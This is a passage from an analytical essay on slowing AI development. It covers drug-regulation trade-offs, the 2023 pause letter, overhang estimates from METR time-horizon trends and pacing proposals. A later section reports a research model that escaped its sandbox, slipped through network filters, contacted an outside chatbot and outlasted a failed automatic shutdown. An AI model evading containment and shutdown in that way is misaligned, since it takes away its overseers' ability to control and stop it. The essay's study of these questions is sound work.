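New drugs were also becoming scarcer in countries that hadn't changed their laws in the same way. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs for a given amount of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen threefold anyway, as Britain's did, American regulation explains a twofold fall instead of a sixfold one.

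None of this bears directly on Kelsey's decision, because she used a 1938 law that required American companies to show that their drugs were safe. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so a rule that drugs must work would not have stopped it. Her success is therefore weak evidence for the 1962 law, whose costs are also weak evidence against what she did.

It is easy to count only the delays that turned out well. In an invented example, a regulator holds ten drugs back for two years. One would have killed 5,000 people, and the other nine would each have saved 400 lives a year. The delay prevents 5,000 deaths and causes 9 × 400 × 2 = 7,200, but the 5,000 prevented deaths are much easier to see. *Drug safety* describes a study that found 462 medicines withdrawn for safety reasons in at least one country between 1953 and 2013. Nobody can compile a similar list of the people who would have lived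 if a drug had arrived sooner.

The right amount of caution also depends on what happens to people while they wait. Someone who can't sleep loses little by waiting for a new sedative, while someone with pancreatic cancer may die before a careful trial can help them. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites a calculation that regulators should accept a risk of about 24 to 28 per cent of approving a useless drug for pancreatic cancer, instead of the usual 2.5 per cent.

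American regulators have since tried to vary the length of the delay. More than half of the products the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022 had a special designation or used a faster route (*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*). In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews after a 1992 law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, they estimated that about 56,000 years were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe.

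Drug regulators can delay a sedative without delaying a cancer drug, but slower AI would delay minor and important uses together, since the same model can write advertisements and help look for treatments. A fair count has to include the treatments lost to that delay, as well as a kind of harm that drug regulators seldom face. They can withdraw a bad medicine, but people might be unable to withdraw an AI system that had escaped its developers' control.

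### What the 2023 letter asked for

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk were among the first to sign. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory agreed to pause.

To judge whether a pause would have helped, we first have to say what it would have been.

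| | What the letter asked for | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops | All AI laboratories, with governments imposing a halt if they refuse | Who would check, especially abroad |
| What stops | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | How to tell in advance that a system will be more powerful |
| What continues | Other AI research, especially work to make existing systems safer | Whether companies may build data centres, collect data and test better training methods |
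| What people do with the time | Write shared safety rules, with outside experts to audit them | What happens if the rules aren't ready |

The second row matters most. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Further training then turns it into a useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results.

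Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds from figures OpenAI has since published that GPT-5.2's pretraining had hardly improved on that of GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the pretraining stage. So a ban on bigger pretrained models would have changed little at OpenAI, while a ban on all training that improved on GPT-4 would have stopped a great deal.

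People who want a slowdown have become more precise since then. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies relabel capabilities research as something else. The simplest rule would count everything a company does as capabilities research, but that would leave the company no computing power for safety research.

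### How a pause could have helped

Six months would have been a long time for outside researchers, who had had GPT-4 for only a week when the letter appeared. They could have kept studying it while nobody trained a successor. Every later system might then have arrived up to six months later, after that much more safety research.

A pause could also have given governments time to catch up. In March 2023 no government had an institute for testing the most capable models. Britain and the United States both announced one that November. But a six-month pause beginning in March would have ended in September, before either institute existed, so this argument holds only if the pause had lasted longer or had led governments to move faster.

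An advocate of the letter might find the argument from precedent more convincing than either of these, because a first pause is practice for later ones. Only a handful of companies could train a system like GPT-4 in 2023, so fewer would have had to agree than in 2026. They would have had to decide what counts as training and how to check each other's compliance. On this view, even a pause that achieved nothing else would have left tested rules for 2026, when companies did begin to pause.

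### How it could have backfired

Critics worry most about an overhang, meaning unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability afterwards. If companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during a six-month pause, they could train a much stronger system as soon as it ended. They would then skip the intermediate systems whose smaller failures might have warned people.

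A pause could also let less careful developers catch up. If leaders who are a year ahead stop for six months while others continue, their lead falls to six months, and they may feel less able to delay a release for safety reasons. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, which shows why rivals might have doubted each other.

Another objection is that safety researchers need advanced models to study. For example, they couldn't have tested ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning before models reasoned at length. This is a strong argument against stopping for decades at the level of GPT-4, but a weaker one against stopping for six months, because a pause delays the dangerous behaviour along with the chance to study it.

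A pause that included all the less careful developers would avoid the danger they pose. The danger of an overhang would remain even if everybody stopped, and its size can be estimated roughly.

### A six-month stop at the pace of 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached 27 hours.

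If a share f of underlying progress continues during a six-month stop, the jump afterwards is

2^(f × 6 ÷ 3.6)

| Share of progress that continues | Jump when the stop ends | Time horizon after the jump | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27 hours | 6 months |
| Half | About 1.8 times | 48 hours | 3 months |
| All | About 3.2 times | 86 hours | None |

If all underlying progress continues during the stop, the world still reaches 86 hours on the same date, but in one jump, without the models in between. If half continues, the jump is smaller and the lasting delay is three months. A pause therefore can't produce both the full overhang its critics fear and the full delay its supporters hope for.

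The calculation assumes that the trend would have continued without the stop, that f stays constant, and that companies can turn their accumulated progress into a finished model immediately. Training takes time, so the real jump would probably be spread over weeks or months. At this pace, a company that releases one major model every six months also produces a 3.2-fold jump without pausing.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Changing it by 10 per cent either way gives a largest jump of between 2.9 and 3.6 times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that changes them all by the same factor wouldn't affect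 the jump.

It is less clear that the figures apply outside METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecasts gave time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If Naam is right, a six-month stop would have led to a smaller jump in practical work.

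Progress was also slower when the letter appeared. METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the years up to early 2025. At that rate, six months of progress would have produced a jump of only about 1.8 times, so the overhang was a weaker objection to the 2023 letter than it would be to the same letter now.

### How much progress would continue?

The right value of f depends on where progress comes from. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would agree on a series of loss limits and not go below one until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that its loss has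 fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. A summary of his article, Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models on a combined score for many tests of ability:

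| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes two further problems that Anthropic raises. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, which would create an overhang of know-how.

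Kaplan also says that better methods have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs. Even a ban on runs above that threshold would have allowed most of these models.

Some of the work on better methods could easily continue during a pause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. People can collect and filter text without training a powerful system, though gains measured in small models may not carry over to large ones.

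Other improvements need large experiments. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical design that saves almost nothing in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers limited to small runs might discard that design, or not discover its value until the pause ended.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that allows a rough estimate of f:

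software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If a pause cut the computing power for experiments by three-quarters but left the researchers in place, progress would continue at 0.25^0.45, or about 54 per cent, of its normal speed. That is close to the middle row of the table of jumps. The formula is only a model, but it implies that a pause that stopped large training runs and left the chips free for experiments would delay progress much less.

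AI systems now do some of the research labour too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half, because Anthropic also had more computing power for experiments. On either estimate, the terms of a pause would have to specify whether companies could keep using their best existing models to design the next ones.

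### Should deep learning have started earlier?

Some people who worry about AI think deep learning began too late. If researchers had taken up neural networks seriously in the 1990s, computers would have been too weak to make them dangerous, and people could have studied how they work for many years. That would have eased Collingridge's dilemma, because problems would have been found while the technology was still easy to change. A dangerous system might also have needed one of the world's few supercomputers, which would have been easier to guard than thousands of data centres.

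The difficulty is that more years of research on neural networks would probably also have produced powerful systems sooner. Suppose people have twelve years to prepare for a dangerous system, but can study the right kind of AI only in the last three. With an earlier start, they have eight years and can study it throughout. If a year with the right kind of system is worth k years without one, the late start is worth 9 + 3k and the early start 8k. The early start is better if k is greater than 1.8. (The numbers of years are invented.)

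k seems quite likely to be that large, since much of what researchers know about controlling language models comes from experiments on language models. But the supercomputer argument holds only if it takes years to make the system run on cheaper machines. If it took months, people would have faced the same danger in 2009 with less preparation. The early start also needs a cause, most obviously cheaper computers, which would have removed the weakness that was supposed to keep early networks safe.

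"Slower AI" can mean that powerful systems arrive later, as with a pause, or that their development takes more years, as with an early start. Someone who thinks AI has moved too fast should say which they want, because a change that achieves one can undo the other.

### OpenAI and Anthropic slow down

In 2026 companies began to stop some of their work voluntarily. In August, OpenAI said it was slowing its training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

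The second pause was broader. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

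OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It abandoned the training run that had produced the escaped model and planned to start again. It also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

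Some practices changed as well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, says developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. The company admits it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its most advanced training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

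The pause gave OpenAI time to make these useful repairs, but we can learn little from them about how a slower world would have turned out. On METR's trend, eleven days of progress lengthens the time horizon by about 7%. If the pause did delay OpenAI by eleven days, or cause a jump afterwards, the effect would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between models.

OpenAI's rivals also kept working, so its pause couldn't show what happens when everyone stops. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had raised the possibility of a joint pause with them earlier in September. Siddiqui expected agreement to be difficult. OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that short of computing power gives up less by slowing down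 than it normally would.

Anthropic's delay was longer but covered less of its work. In November it moved the start of pretraining for its next major model to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and assigned more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The delay doesn't apply to the rest of its research (EconoTimes 2026, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*), so Anthropic can keep improving its methods.

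The pauses are better evidence about whether a slower path was possible. OpenAI has now stopped training while its competitors continued, though in 2023 it was reasonable to think no leading company ever would. But it stopped after a specific failure, and for days rather than months, so it is still hard to imagine the companies of 2023 agreeing to a six-month pause because of an open letter.

### A world where nobody worried

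David Manheim's *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines AI developing more slowly without a pause. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. In the story, no company sets out to build AGI safely because Yudkowsky never has his early conversations about the danger. Language models arrive as dull office software that answers customers and negotiates prices. Investment grows slowly until about 2026, when large firms realise how much better bigger models work.

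They then spend billions on chips that have had several more years to improve. By 2028 AI is almost as advanced as a forecast of fast progress predicts for the real world, but companies have already handed it much of their decision-making, and hardly anyone has studied how to control it. Manheim says this is fiction, not evidence. He offers it as a warning against assuming that a world without Yudkowsky would have had more time to solve the same problems.

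The story begins with a small change, in which a few conversations never happen, but it also assumes that Hinton and Russell never worry about AI and that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Hinton says the abilities of recent chatbots changed his mind, so he might well have become worried in any world that had them. Alan Turing suggested in 1951, long before Yudkowsky was born, that machines might one day take control. The concern could have come later or from other people, but it is hard to believe that nobody would have had it.

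A defender can reply that founders matter. Solar panel development, for instance, slowed for years when excitement and money ran short, even though people had long known that the panels worked. A slower start is therefore plausible, but this doesn't explain why nobody would have worried once the models became capable.

Manheim's claim that a later start would lead to a faster finish depends on an overhang of chips. AI companies paid for much of the recent improvement in chips, so without their spending the hardware needs another source of funding. In Manheim's story, cryptocurrency and other uses pay for some of it, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, licenses its technology to other firms. This fixes the inconsistency but makes the story depend on another event. The added details also make the story seem more likely than it is, as they did for the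 forecasters Tversky and Kahneman studied.

His claim that the quiet world would be less safe has better support. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, and companies later used this approach to turn language models into helpful chatbots. Without those researchers, chatbots might have arrived later and behaved worse.

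In Manheim's story, AI catches up by 2028 despite its slow start, and the story ends badly only if the neglect of safety continues. Early accidents lead companies to buy monitoring software and carry on, while governments write narrow rules about particular failures. The history of medicine suggests that a complacent industry can change faster than that. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide without testing whether it was poisonous, and it killed about 100 people. The following year, Congress passed the law that Kelsey later used (*Food and drug administration's critical path initiative*). Manheim's world could have recovered in the same way if its first AI disaster had been small enough to survive and clearly caused by AI.
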